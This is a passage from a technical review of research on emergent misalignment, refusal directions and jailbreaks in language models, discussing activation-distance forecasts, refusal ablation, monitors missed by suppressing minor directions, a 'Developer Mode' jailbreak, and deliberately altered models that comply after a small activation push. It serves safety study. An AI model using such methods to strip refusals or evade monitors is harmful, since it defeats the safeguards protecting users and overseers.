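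Comparing against a matched harmless fine-tune removes much of this background movement, but not all of it. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) compared harmful and harmless fine-tunes on medical, legal and security data using sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into a small number of features chosen from many thousands. Most of the 200 features with the largest increases and the 200 with the largest decreases had no apparent connection to alignment. Many responded instead to particular tokens or to the structure of the conversation.

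Training runs also vary by chance. In Kaplan's experiment, two fully harmful versions of Qwen that differed only in their random seed had power-seeking readings that differed by 16 percent of the full shift, while changing the test prompts moved the readings by only 1 to 3 percent. An error estimate based only on the prompts would therefore make the reading from a single training run look far more precise than it is.

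## Distance to the training data as a forecast of emergent misalignment

Li and colleagues, who questioned the shared misalignment direction, also tested a forecast that can be made before training, unlike a trait projection. They expected the effects of harmful training to spread most to prompts that the original model represents similarly to the training prompts.

### The forecasting experiment

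Li and colleagues began with 2,000 user prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Some prompts, such as a request to translate a sentence, leave little room for a harmful answer. To remove them, the team told a small Qwen model to be evil, had it answer every prompt, and kept the 822 prompts whose answers a judge model scored above 50 out of 100 for harm.

They then ran the harmful dataset's prompts through the original model and averaged the last-token activations at a middle layer. The result is the center of the training data, $\mu$. The forecast for a test prompt with activation $x$ is its cosine distance from that center:

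$$d=1-\cos(x,\mu).$$

They fine-tuned the model only after that, then had it answer the 822 prompts and scored each answer for harm from 0 to 100. They did this in 12 settings, each pairing one of six models (14 to 32 billion parameters) with training data containing insecure code, bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless extreme-sports advice.

Prompts nearer the center got more harmful answers in all 12 settings, with an average Spearman correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. The same distances had an average correlation of only −0.07 with the harm scores of the original models' answers, so the pattern appeared with training.

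### From groups of prompts to single prompts

The −0.73 describes groups of prompts. Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance, divided them into bins of up to 20, and correlated the bins' average distance and harm, which can make a weak relationship look strong. If the relationship is linear and the correlation for single prompts is $r$, the correlation for bins of $n$ prompts is about

$$R=\frac{r}{\sqrt{r^2+(1-r^2)/n}}.$$

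The average Pearson correlation for the bins was −0.72. With $n=20$, that corresponds to about −0.22 for single prompts, so distance explains about 5 percent of the variation in their scores. The forecast can identify groups of prompts at greater risk, but it is not very informative for any one prompt.

Some of the remaining variation comes from the scoring. Each prompt got only one answer, and on 200 answers the judge's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.60 with human scores. Agreement with two other judge models was about the same. Random scoring errors would make the relationship look weaker than it is, but a consistent bias could exaggerate it, for example if the judge scored bad advice more harshly than other harmful text.

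A single harm score also leaves out what kind of harm occurs. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) compared eight open models and 13 fine-tuning datasets. They found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment can misbehave in very different ways.

Li and colleagues report the best layer for each setting, which favors strong correlations, but this is unlikely to explain the result. With about 42 bins, chance correlations have a standard deviation of roughly 0.16. If 60 layers had independent chance correlations, the strongest negative one would average about −0.36. The correlation was also strong across many layers.

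Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, predicted scores for individual questions instead of bins. They averaged the scores of 50 or 100 answers to each question to reduce noise. Their predictor was a regression on the original model's activations for each question, measured along 150 random directions, many of which the regression gave no weight. On questions left out of the fit, it explained 22 to 52 percent of the variation in harmlessness scores across three combinations of model, training data and test questions. The original model's activations therefore carry some information about how harmless the fine-tuned model's answers to a particular question will be. But fitting the regression required scores from the fine-tuned model, so this was not a forecast made before training.

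### Room for a harmful answer

Distance could predict harm because open-ended prompts happen to lie near the training data. A request for advice leaves more room for a harmful answer than a request to fix grammar. Li and colleagues had a judge model rate how much freedom each prompt gives the respondent. More open-ended prompts lay closer to the medical, financial and sports datasets, in all of which people ask for advice. They found no such strong relationship for insecure code.

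In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) had a judge model rate, without seeing any answers, how much room each prompt left for a coherent but misaligned answer. After harmful fine-tuning, prompts that left more room tended to get more misaligned answers.

The near-zero correlation in the original models doesn't rule out this explanation, because those models give too few harmful answers to show which prompts would allow them. A more useful test includes models that give harmful answers without having been trained on the harmful data. Li and colleagues ran this test on all 2,000 prompts, using distance from the insecure-code data. They compared fine-tuned models with original models that were either instructed to be evil or shown eight examples of evil answers. The table gives Spearman correlations between distance and harm, again calculated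 across bins.

| Model | Trained on insecure code | Told to be evil | Shown eight evil answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.86 | −0.08 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −0.64 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | −0.65 | −0.66 | 0.77 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.84 | 0.69 | 0.72 |

In three of the four models, only fine-tuning produced a strong negative correlation, which supports the forecast. In Olmo, however, an instruction to be evil produced the same correlation as training on insecure code, so distance may have reflected something about the prompts. Li and colleagues conclude from the evil instruction's average correlation of −0.08 that there is no trend, but that average combines strong correlations in opposite directions.

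Distance to the training data may largely reflect whether a prompt asks for the same kind of task. Askin and colleagues trained models on misaligned answers from 12 combinations of three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization). Misalignment spread more strongly to prompts with the same task than to prompts on the same subject. For example, a model trained on bad medical tutoring would be more likely to give misaligned answers when tutoring someone in finance than when summarizing a medical text.

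Li and colleagues' format experiment fits this result. On the standard test questions, most of which are ordinary conversation, datasets in programming format produced about half as much misalignment as conversational versions with the same content. The programming datasets lay far from the medical, financial and sports advice in activation space, but that doesn't show that they lay further from the test prompts. A model might also learn less of the harmful behavior from examples in programming format, which would reduce misalignment whatever the distance.

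### Why nearby prompts change together

Fine-tuning changes weights that all prompts share, so prompts with similar activations should shift in similar ways. Zhang and colleagues tested this in two Qwen models by measuring how much of each test question's activation lay along the 128 main directions of variation among the training prompts. At the last token in layer 32, this overlap explained 84 percent of the variation in how closely the question's shift resembled the training prompts' shifts, compared with 3 percent for overlap with random directions. The relationship was much weaker when the team averaged activations over the whole prompt, and at layer 64, the last layer, where overlap explained 26 percent.

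Shifting together doesn't necessarily mean becoming harmful. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) trained four models on appropriate advice to keep and share research data. The models then gave similar advice about private data, such as the records of a mobile app's users. Misaligned answers to these privacy questions rose from at most 2.4 percent to between 12 and 31 percent, but stayed below 1 percent on the eight standard questions for emergent misalignment.

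The original models represented the privacy questions much like the training questions, and training shifted both sets of representations in similar ways. The team deliberately worded the two sets of questions similarly, but rewording the test questions reduced the effect without removing it. Distance can therefore suggest where a trained behavior will spread, even when every training example is harmless. It doesn't measure whether the behavior will be harmful there, which depends on the new context.

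### The Gemma reversal

Li and colleagues also tried L2 distance. For Gemma-3-27B trained on insecure code, prompts further from the center by L2 distance got more harmful answers, while those further away by cosine distance got less harmful ones.

The activations in this model had very large norms, averaging about 62,000. The norms varied widely but the directions hardly did, with cosines between 0.95 and 0.99, an extreme case of anisotropy. As a result, across bins, L2 distance had a correlation of 0.99 with the activation's norm, and the norm had a correlation of 0.75 with harm, so L2 distance rose with harm too.

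If $\theta$ is the angle between a prompt's activation and the center, the squared L2 distance is

$$\|x-\mu\|^2=\big(\|x\|-\|\mu\|\cos\theta\big)^2+\|\mu\|^2\sin^2\theta.$$

Suppose the center has a length of 45,000. For an activation whose cosine with the center is 0.97, increasing its length from 50,000 to 75,000 raises its L2 distance to the center from about 12,600 to 33,200. For an activation of length 62,000, going from the highest cosine in the range to the lowest raises the distance from about 18,600 to 23,800. This change in length therefore raises the distance about four times as much as the change in cosine.

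The reversal did not occur when the same Gemma model was trained on bad medical advice. Longer activations were still associated with more harmful answers, but they were now nearer to the center by L2 distance (correlation −0.89), so L2 and cosine distance both fell as harm rose.

Li and colleagues do not identify the cause, but a possible one follows from the formula. Lengthening an activation increases its L2 distance from the center if its length is already above $\|\mu\|\cos\theta$, and decreases the distance below that point. With a center of length 80,000, the same change from 50,000 to 75,000 would lower the distance from about 33,800 to 19,600. The two results would follow if the medical center were longer than most test activations and the insecure-code center were shorter.

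The agreement between the two distances in the medical model therefore only weakly supports L2. In both Gemma models, L2 distance mostly followed activation length, which happened to give the expected sign in the medical one. Rescaling every activation and the center to length 1 would prevent this, because the squared L2 distance then equals $2-2\cos\theta$ and ranks prompts exactly as cosine distance does. But rescaling also discards length, which itself predicted harm.

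Li and colleagues regard the reversal as specific to Gemma 3. Long activations also occur in the wider Gemma family. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) reports that average activation length in a 46-layer Gemma model grows from about 940 in the first layer to 42,900 in the last. But long activations alone wouldn't cause a reversal, because L2 distance follows length only when lengths vary much more than directions do.

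### Small changes to a prompt

The main experiment compared prompts on many subjects. Li and colleagues then tested whether distance could predict differences between versions of the same question. They created versions of the eight standard questions by paraphrasing them or by adding one or a few random tokens to the end. For each version with added tokens, they averaged the harm scores of 30 answers from the fine-tuned model.

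Adding tokens to a question barely changes its meaning, but it had a large effect on the answers. Across four models, the average spread in harm scores among versions of the same question was 52 to 74 points. Some of this may be sampling noise. If the spread is the gap between the highest and lowest of 200 versions, and single answers vary with a standard deviation of 30 points, chance alone would produce a gap of about 30 points.

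A token added to the end of a prompt becomes its last token, so Li and colleagues averaged activations over the answer's tokens instead. They computed correlations for each question and then averaged them. The table compares distance with projections onto two directions, the model's own misalignment direction and a new one they fitted to harm scores. A useful distance should correlate negatively with harm, and a useful projection should correlate positively.

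| Model and training data | Change to the prompt | Distance | Misalignment direction | Fitted direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, medical advice | Added tokens | −0.06 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, medical advice | Paraphrase | −0.23 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Gemma-3-27B, insecure code | Added tokens | −0.10 | −0.06 | 0.55 |
| Gemma-3-27B, insecure code | Paraphrase | −0.03 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, insecure code | Added tokens | −0.12 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
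| Qwen3.5-27B, insecure code | Paraphrase | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.33 |

Distance predicted almost nothing, even though the activations moved. The versions with added tokens accounted for between 31 and 64 percent of the variance in activations, depending on the model. Cosine distance can miss even a large movement because it gives the same value to every activation at the same angle from the center. The result is also consistent with the idea that distance mainly separates kinds of request, since every version of a question is the same kind of request.

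### Fitting a direction to harm scores

The fitted direction, which Li and colleagues call the generalization direction, comes from ridge regression. For each of the 822 prompts, they took the original model's activation $x_i$, averaged over its answer, and the harm score $y_i$ of the fine-tuned model's answer. They then looked for a direction $v$ along which the activations, measured from the training center, match the scores:

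$$v=\arg\min_w\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big((x_i-\mu)^\top w-y_i\big)^2+\alpha\|w\|^2.$$

The first term is the average squared error. An activation has thousands of entries and there are only 822 prompts, so many different directions could match the scores almost perfectly by fitting noise. The second term reduces this overfitting by penalizing large weights. Li and colleagues chose its strength, $\alpha$, by repeatedly fitting on part of the data and testing on the rest.

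The penalty has the greatest effect on directions in which the activations barely vary. If $s_j$ is the average squared value of the centered activations along their $j$th main direction, and $c_j$ is the average product of those values with the harm scores, the weight on that direction is

$$w_j=\frac{c_j}{s_j+\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha=1$, a direction with $s_j=100$ keeps 99 percent of its unpenalized weight, while one with $s_j=0.01$ keeps 1 percent. The penalty therefore limits the kind of noise that ruined the Mahalanobis distance in *SCARCE*.

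The projection $(x-\mu)^\top v$ is useful for ranking prompts, but its value is not a sensible estimate of the harm score. The formula has no constant term, so it predicts zero harm for a prompt exactly at the training center, where the distance forecast is highest.

On the reworded questions, the fitted direction had correlations of 0.33 to 0.75, higher than the other two measures in all six rows. These correlations again use bins, with 20 of equal width for each question. A bin at either end may contain very few versions but counts as much as one with many. The layers differ from those in the comparison with evil instructions (layer 20 instead of 39 in Gemma, for example). If the team chose them using the perturbation results, the correlations are somewhat too high.

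The direction also can't serve as a warning before training, because fitting it requires 822 scored answers from the fine-tuned model. Even after the fit, the original model has to answer each new prompt before anyone can compute the projection. Having the fine-tuned model answer instead would take about as much computation and show its behavior directly.

### Similarity between safety data and later training data

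A related forecast is based on comparing two training datasets. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (Hsiung, Pang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether refusal training is easier to undo when its examples resemble the data used for later fine-tuning.

The team built their own safety-trained models so that they could control the refusal examples. They trained base models to follow instructions, mixing in refusals of harmful requests. They ranked the candidate refusals by their average cosine similarity to the examples in the dataset they would later fine-tune on, using the last token of each answer. They trained one version of a model on the 1,000 or 5,000 most similar refusals and another on the same number of the least similar. They then fine-tuned both versions on the later dataset and measured the share of unsafe answers to harmful requests.

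*Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* used four datasets for the later fine-tuning: Alpaca, a set of chat summaries, 100 harmful examples and 100 harmless lists. After training on 5,000 refusals and then on Alpaca, Llama-2-7B gave unsafe answers 44.7 percent of the time when the refusals were similar to Alpaca and 39.7 percent when they were dissimilar. A later version of the paper added a fifth model, Qwen3-0.6B. Across all five models, without any added defense, the version trained on similar refusals was less safe in 35 of 36 comparisons. The exception was Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on the 100 harmful examples.

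That consistency is impressive, but in three of the models the version with similar refusals was already less safe before the later fine-tuning. The table shows the average difference in the rate of unsafe answers between the two versions, in percentage points, calculated from the published results.

| Model | Before later fine-tuning | After later fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.3 | 2.6 |
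| Llama-2-13B | 5.8 | 6.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.5 | 9.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.2 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | −0.8 | 3.9 |

In Llama-2-13B and Gemma-2-9B, the difference grew little or shrank. Similar refusals may have provided weaker safety training from the start, perhaps because they covered a narrower range of requests. Llama-2-7B and Qwen3-0.6B are better tests of whether similarity makes safeguards easier to undo, because their two versions started out about equally safe. The differences that later appeared were small, at 2.6 and 3.9 points.

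Similarity to harmful data was also not the best guide to which harmless examples weaken refusal. Hsiung and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on the 100 Alpaca examples most similar to harmful ones, and it then gave unsafe answers 41 percent of the time. It did so 56 percent of the time after training on 100 examples from a single cluster of Alpaca, mostly requests for lists. The same comparison on Dolly gave 52 and 69 percent. They attribute the damage to how much the examples in a cluster resemble one another, which a distance to harmful data doesn't measure. But the comparison used only one cluster from each dataset, so the list or classification format of the examples could be responsible instead.

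## Whether a measured shift causes the change in behavior

Cao and colleagues found that separation at the template's last token fell as harmful compliance rose in their fine-tunes, but they didn't test whether the loss of separation caused the rise in compliance. Fine-tuning could have caused each separately. To test this, researchers have to change the activations while keeping the prompt and weights fixed, then see whether the model's answers change. Removing a component from the activations tests whether the behavior depends on it, and adding the component tests whether it is enough to produce the behavior.

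### Intervening on the refusal direction

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues tested whether the refusal direction causes refusals in 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. When they removed the component along this direction from every activation, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. When they added the direction to activations for harmless requests, the models refused them. For example, a Gemma model asked about the health benefits of yoga answered that the information could be dangerous. Removing the direction barely changed most models' scores on tests of knowledge and math, so the removal had not simply broken them.

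The direction wasn't the only influence on safety, though. With it removed, Llama-2 7B gave harmful help on 79.9 percent of test requests, but on only 22.6 percent when the developer's standing safety instructions preceded the request.

These interventions show that refusal can be switched off along this direction, but not that jailbreaks switch it off this way. Arditi and colleagues' evidence about jailbreaks came from one example, a string of odd characters that jailbroke a small Qwen model. Adding it to harmful requests lowered the cosine similarity between the requests' activations and the refusal direction to about the level of harmless requests, while random strings of the same length left it high. They called the direction an existence proof and said its meaning was unclear.

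### Many directions with the same effect

Later work found that the direction is not unique. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by optimization instead of subtracting averages. A direction had to produce refusals when added and remove them when taken away, with little effect on harmless requests. They found whole cones of such directions. A cone contains every combination

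$$r=\lambda_1 b_1+\dots+\lambda_N b_N,\qquad \lambda_i\ge 0,$$

where the $b_i$ are directions at right angles to one another and at least one $\lambda_i$ is above zero. All the Gemma, Qwen and Llama models they tested had cones of up to five dimensions, but the weakest directions in a cone got worse as dimensions were added, especially in small models.

A simple model shows how different directions can have the same effect on refusal. Suppose refusal in the later layers depends on a weighted sum $g\cdot x$, where $g$ has length 1 and a higher sum makes refusal more likely. Adding a direction $d$ of length 1 with strength $\alpha$ changes the sum by $\alpha\,g\cdot d$, so any direction with a positive cosine with $g$ promotes refusal. If two directions each have a cosine of 0.7 with $g$, and their components perpendicular to $g$ are orthogonal, their cosine with each other is only 0.49. A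 shift of −10 along either one lowers the sum by 7. But the projection on the first direction falls by 10 when the shift is along the first direction and by 4.9 when it is along the second, even though the effect on refusal is the same.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, report results that fit this account. They computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests that were harmful, incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. Cosine similarities between the directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, yet adding any of them raised refusals of harmful and benign requests in nearly the same way. The choice of direction mostly affected how the model worded its refusal. Removing directions had less uniform effects. Without the safety direction, models mostly stopped refusing on safety grounds but still declined roughly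 30 to 50 percent of requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities.

The most recent test, *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026), compares safety refusals with refusals given only because the model was told to refuse. One direction was enough to add or remove safety refusals in a Llama and a Qwen model, and several distinct directions each worked about equally well. When the models were instructed to refuse everything, including harmless questions, even five dimensions didn't give reliable control. The safety-refusal result is compatible with refusal cones, because one direction can be sufficient without being the only one that works.

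### Right angles and independence

Removing one direction from an activation doesn't change the activation's projection onto an orthogonal direction at that layer, but later layers can mix the two. Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction orthogonal to the usual difference-of-means direction. Removing either one weakened the other in later layers.

Two refusal directions can be at right angles and still not be independent, because removing one can change the activation along the other in a later layer. For example, take an activation of (100, 6, 4), where the second and third numbers are the components along the two directions. Suppose the next layer adds half of the second number to the third, giving (100, 6, 7). If we remove the first refusal direction before that layer, the layer receives (100, 0, 4) and leaves it unchanged. The component along the other refusal direction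 is then 4 instead of 7, and the activation's cosine with that direction is 0.040 instead of 0.070.

Now suppose the next layer adds 3 percent of the first number to the third instead. The third number ends up as 7 whether or not we removed the second direction, and its cosine stays at 0.070. Removing the third direction doesn't affect the second either. Wollschläger and colleagues call such a pair *representationally independent*. If $x^{(l)}_{-\mu}$ is the activation at layer $l$ when direction $\mu$ has been removed throughout the model, the definition requires

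$$\cos(x^{(l)},\lambda)=\cos(x^{(l)}_{-\mu},\lambda)\quad\text{and}\quad \cos(x^{(l)},\mu)=\cos(x^{(l)}_{-\lambda},\mu)$$

at every layer tested. In practice the search only makes the two sides nearly equal.

The search found several nearly independent directions. Removing any one of them disabled refusal more often than removing a random direction, though directions found later tended to be weaker. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of them together disabled refusal more often, and removing four or more did so more often than removing the difference-of-means direction. These results are good evidence that the directions contribute separately. However, the search trained every direction toward answers the model gave with the original refusal direction removed, and Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge that using the same targets may have limited how distinct the mechanisms are. Two directions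 can also pass the cosine test and still affect the same decision later in the model.

### Smaller directions that shape refusal

To find the directions in which safety training changes activations, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse jailbreaks. They then fitted a linear map, $x'\approx Wx+b$, from the model's activations before training to its activations after. They call the space formed by the main directions of $W-I$ the safety residual space, where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves activations unchanged.

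The largest (dominant) direction predicted whether the model would refuse, with high accuracy in the later layers. Smaller directions responded to features of particular jailbreaks. One at layer 14 responded to words such as "imagine" and "hypothetical", and another to mentions of ChatGPT, which are common in role-play jailbreaks. A third responded to imaginary scenarios combined with a demand for a cheerful opening. Removing that third direction stopped the model from refusing one family of jailbreaks that use this combination, but it still refused the others. Removing the dominant direction at a late layer eliminated the refusals the model had learned.

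Some of the smaller directions also predicted refusal. At each layer, the best of the first 100 came close to the accuracy of a conventional refusal direction, although its cosine similarity with that direction was near zero. Picking the best of 100 tends to inflate accuracy, but the result agrees with the finding that refusal has no single direction.

The smaller directions also affect the dominant one. Pan and colleagues lowered refusals both by suppressing most of the smaller directions and by rewording jailbreaks to avoid the words that triggered refusal. Rewording moved the projection on the dominant direction toward the values for harmless prompts, but suppressing the smaller directions moved it away from them. A monitor that detects lost refusal by a shift toward those values would catch the first change and miss the second. Suppressing so many directions may produce activations that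 no real prompt would, so this failure could be rarer in practice.

### Different procedures, different harm directions

The direction a researcher finds also depends on how they summarize the prompt. Llorente-Saguer (2026, *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*) fitted harm directions in 12 small models from four families, including base, chat and abliterated versions. On the same activations, the difference-of-means direction and the direction optimized for AUROC were only 9 degrees apart on average.

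Changing which tokens the directions were computed from had a much larger effect. In the four chat models, Llorente-Saguer compared directions from the template's last token with directions from a whole-prompt summary, which takes the largest value of each vector entry across tokens. The two directions were about 73 degrees apart (cosine 0.29), but each separated harmful from benign prompts with an AUROC of at least 0.91, even on the other's activations. Removing the template-token direction and refitting lowered AUROC by 0.19 to 0.40 at the template's last token, but by at most 0.02 for the whole-prompt summary.

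Llorente-Saguer concludes that probing finds a direction specific to the procedure, not a unique feature that the model uses. However, the whole-prompt summary combines entries from different tokens, so it isn't an activation that the model computes. This may account for some of the 73 degrees.

Training can also rotate a model's harm direction. In Gemma-3, the harm directions of the base and chat models were 73 degrees apart, compared with 17 to 39 degrees in the other families. With a threshold that flagged 1 percent of benign prompts, the chat model's own direction detected 75 percent of harmful prompts, while the base model's direction detected 17.5 percent. These percentages measure how well harmful prompts can be detected, not whether the models refuse them. The abliterated models had lost their refusal direction, but harmful prompts were about as easy to detect in them as in the chat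 models, and AUROC differed by at most 0.003.

### Restoring refusal with a few changes

If a jailbreak works by shifting certain activations, reversing those shifts should bring refusal back. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, test this one prompt at a time. Their method, LOCA, takes a harmful request that the model refuses and a jailbreak version that it answers, then copies small pieces of the refused prompt's activations into the jailbreak's.

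Each piece is the component of one token's activation along one feature from a sparse autoencoder. If $h_j$ is the jailbreak token's activation, $h_o$ that of the matching token in the plain request, and $v$ the feature's direction, with length 1, the new activation is

$$h_j+v\,v^\top(h_o-h_j).$$

The components orthogonal to $v$ do not change. LOCA estimates which change would bring the first answer token's probabilities closest to those for the refused request, makes that change, and then estimates again.

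In Llama-3.1-8B, LOCA restored refusal after an average of six to eight changes in early layers. It needed about nine in Gemma-3-27B, 10 in Qwen-3-8B and 12 in Gemma-2-2B, and the depth that worked best varied by model. Two earlier methods usually failed even after 20 changes. Both averaged their estimates over all tokens and chose every change at the start, ignoring how one change alters the effect of the next. Kumar and Ahuja had to adapt both methods to this task, which may have made the methods perform worse, but LOCA also performed worse without its token-specific estimates or its repeated updates.

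Changing a model's activations at only a few tokens may be enough to change its behavior. In one case, Llama answered a request about illegal weapons after a long prompt told it to act in a "Developer Mode". Two changes at layer 11 were enough to restore refusal. They strengthened a feature that responds to harmful requests, at a template token, and weakened a feature that responds to requests for code, at a punctuation mark. The prompt had more than 670 tokens, so these two changes would barely affect an average distance over all of them.

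Restoring refusal doesn't prove that the changed features explain the jailbreak, because the same kind of change can make a model refuse harmless requests. For example, adding the refusal direction makes models refuse questions about yoga. LOCA is more realistic because it uses values from a prompt that the model actually refused. But in Llama it worked about as well when Kumar and Ahuja matched the request's tokens at random, which suggests that many tokens in a refused request carry a similar signal. Researchers could test whether the changes are specific to the jailbreak by making the same changes to a harmless prompt in the same wrapper. If the model refused that prompt too, the changes would cause refusal in general and wouldn't explain the jailbreak.

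Under LOCA, refusal also counts as restored when the first token matches that of the original refusal. In about 10 percent of successful jailbreaks of Llama, the harmful answer already began with the same word as the refusal, often "I". Kumar and Ahuja had a judge read the full answers to 50 Llama prompts, and LOCA still did better than the other two methods.

### How easily a push changes the answer

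An activation can also be close to a change in behavior without having crossed over. Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026), in *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, measure this with the Latent Vulnerability Score (LVS). They push a model's activations at one layer by a small vector $\delta$, chosen to encourage a compliant answer, and have a reward model score the answers before and after for harmlessness, $S(y)$ and $S(y')$. The score for one prompt is

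$$\mathrm{LVS}=\frac{\max\big(0,\;S(y)-S(y')\big)}{\log(1+\|\delta\|)+0.0001},$$

and the model's score is the median over prompts. A high LVS means that a small push makes answers much more harmful.

To show that ordinary tests can miss this weakness, Jiang and colleagues trained altered copies of three small chat models. The copies refuse harmful requests as usual but comply after a small, fixed push at a middle layer. The table gives results for each original model, then its altered copy. The optimized push was at most as long as the fixed one, but the search for it didn't use the fixed push's direction.

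| Test | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful help on direct requests | 0%, 0% | 2%, 0% | 13%, 5% |
| Harmful help after an optimized push | 3%, 54% | 9%, 86% | 48%, 82% |
| LVS at the same layer | 0.22, 0.56 | 0.23, 0.71 | 0.08, 0.22 |
| Steps of harmful training to reach 80% compliance | 10, 5 | 17, 5 | 25, 5 |

Random shifts of the same size led to harmful help on at most 12 percent of prompts. Text could also exploit the weakness in the one model pair tested. Optimized suffixes worked on 13 of 25 requests to the altered Llama and on 4 of the same 25 requests to the original.

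A model that already answers harmful requests has an LVS near zero because its harmlessness can't fall much further, so the score is hard to interpret without knowing how the model normally behaves. LVS also depends on the length of the model's activations. If a push of length 1 lowers harmlessness by 4 points, the score is about 5.8. In a model that behaves identically but has activations ten times longer, the equivalent push has length 10 and causes the same drop, but the score is 1.7. This is mostly not a problem when comparing an original model with its copy, but it makes scores hard to compare between different models, such as Gemma and Llama.

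Jiang and colleagues also report that a probe on activations could not distinguish the copies from the originals. But that probe averaged activations over the answer, and both models were writing refusals. At the prompt's last token, the copies' activations were close to those of an openly harmful model through the middle layers and returned toward the original's only near the output. A plain distance from the original at that token would probably have been large, which would have wrongly suggested a change in current behavior but correctly indicated fragility. The uncensored DarkIdol model shows the opposite pattern, because it answers almost everything while its cluster separation looks intact.

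Jiang and colleagues copied the altered models' middle-layer activations into the original models, which then gave harmful help on 17 percent of prompts in Gemma, 55 percent in Llama and 43 percent in Qwen. When they copied in the originals' own activations instead, the rates were 0, 2 and 13 percent. The same activations therefore led to refusal in one model and often to harmful help in another, because the later layers differed. A similar swap at the template's last token, between an aligned model and its fine-tuned version, could test the causal link that Cao and colleagues left open.

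Jiang and colleagues built the altered models deliberately and don't claim that ordinary training produces them. Of four released models with safety training, only Qwen2.5-7B showed a similar but mild weakness. It complied with 16 of 60 harmful requests after its activations were pushed along the harmful direction, and with 8 after they were pushed the same distance in a random direction.

### Equal distances with unequal effects

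In the altered Gemma, adding a vector along the harmful direction, 6 percent as long as a typical activation, raised harmful compliance from 0 to 96 percent. Adding a random vector of the same length had no effect, even though the L2 distance would be the same for both.

This is because shifts of the same length can raise the weighted sum from earlier, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on their cosine with $g$. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to $g$, with a typical cosine of about 1/64, so a random shift would have to be about 64 times as long as one along $g$ to change the sum as much. A shift that long would probably damage the model in other ways.

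A shift's length and its projection onto one direction are not enough to determine its effect on behavior. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) includes a short proof that two shifts with the same length and the same component along a reference direction can affect a weighted sum differently because their remaining components differ. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) explains that even a very large shift at the last layer can barely change the answer if it lies in directions to which the output layer gives little weight.

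Real models don't respond in proportion to a shift either. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) describes plateaus, ranges where small changes to an activation have little effect. It measures sensitivity by turning an activation toward a direction, without changing its length, until the model's response passes a threshold. If that takes 5 degrees toward one direction and 40 toward another, a 20-degree turn is enough only for the first. Mahalanobis distance doesn't account for this difference, because it rescales directions by the spread of the reference data, not by how strongly the later layers respond.
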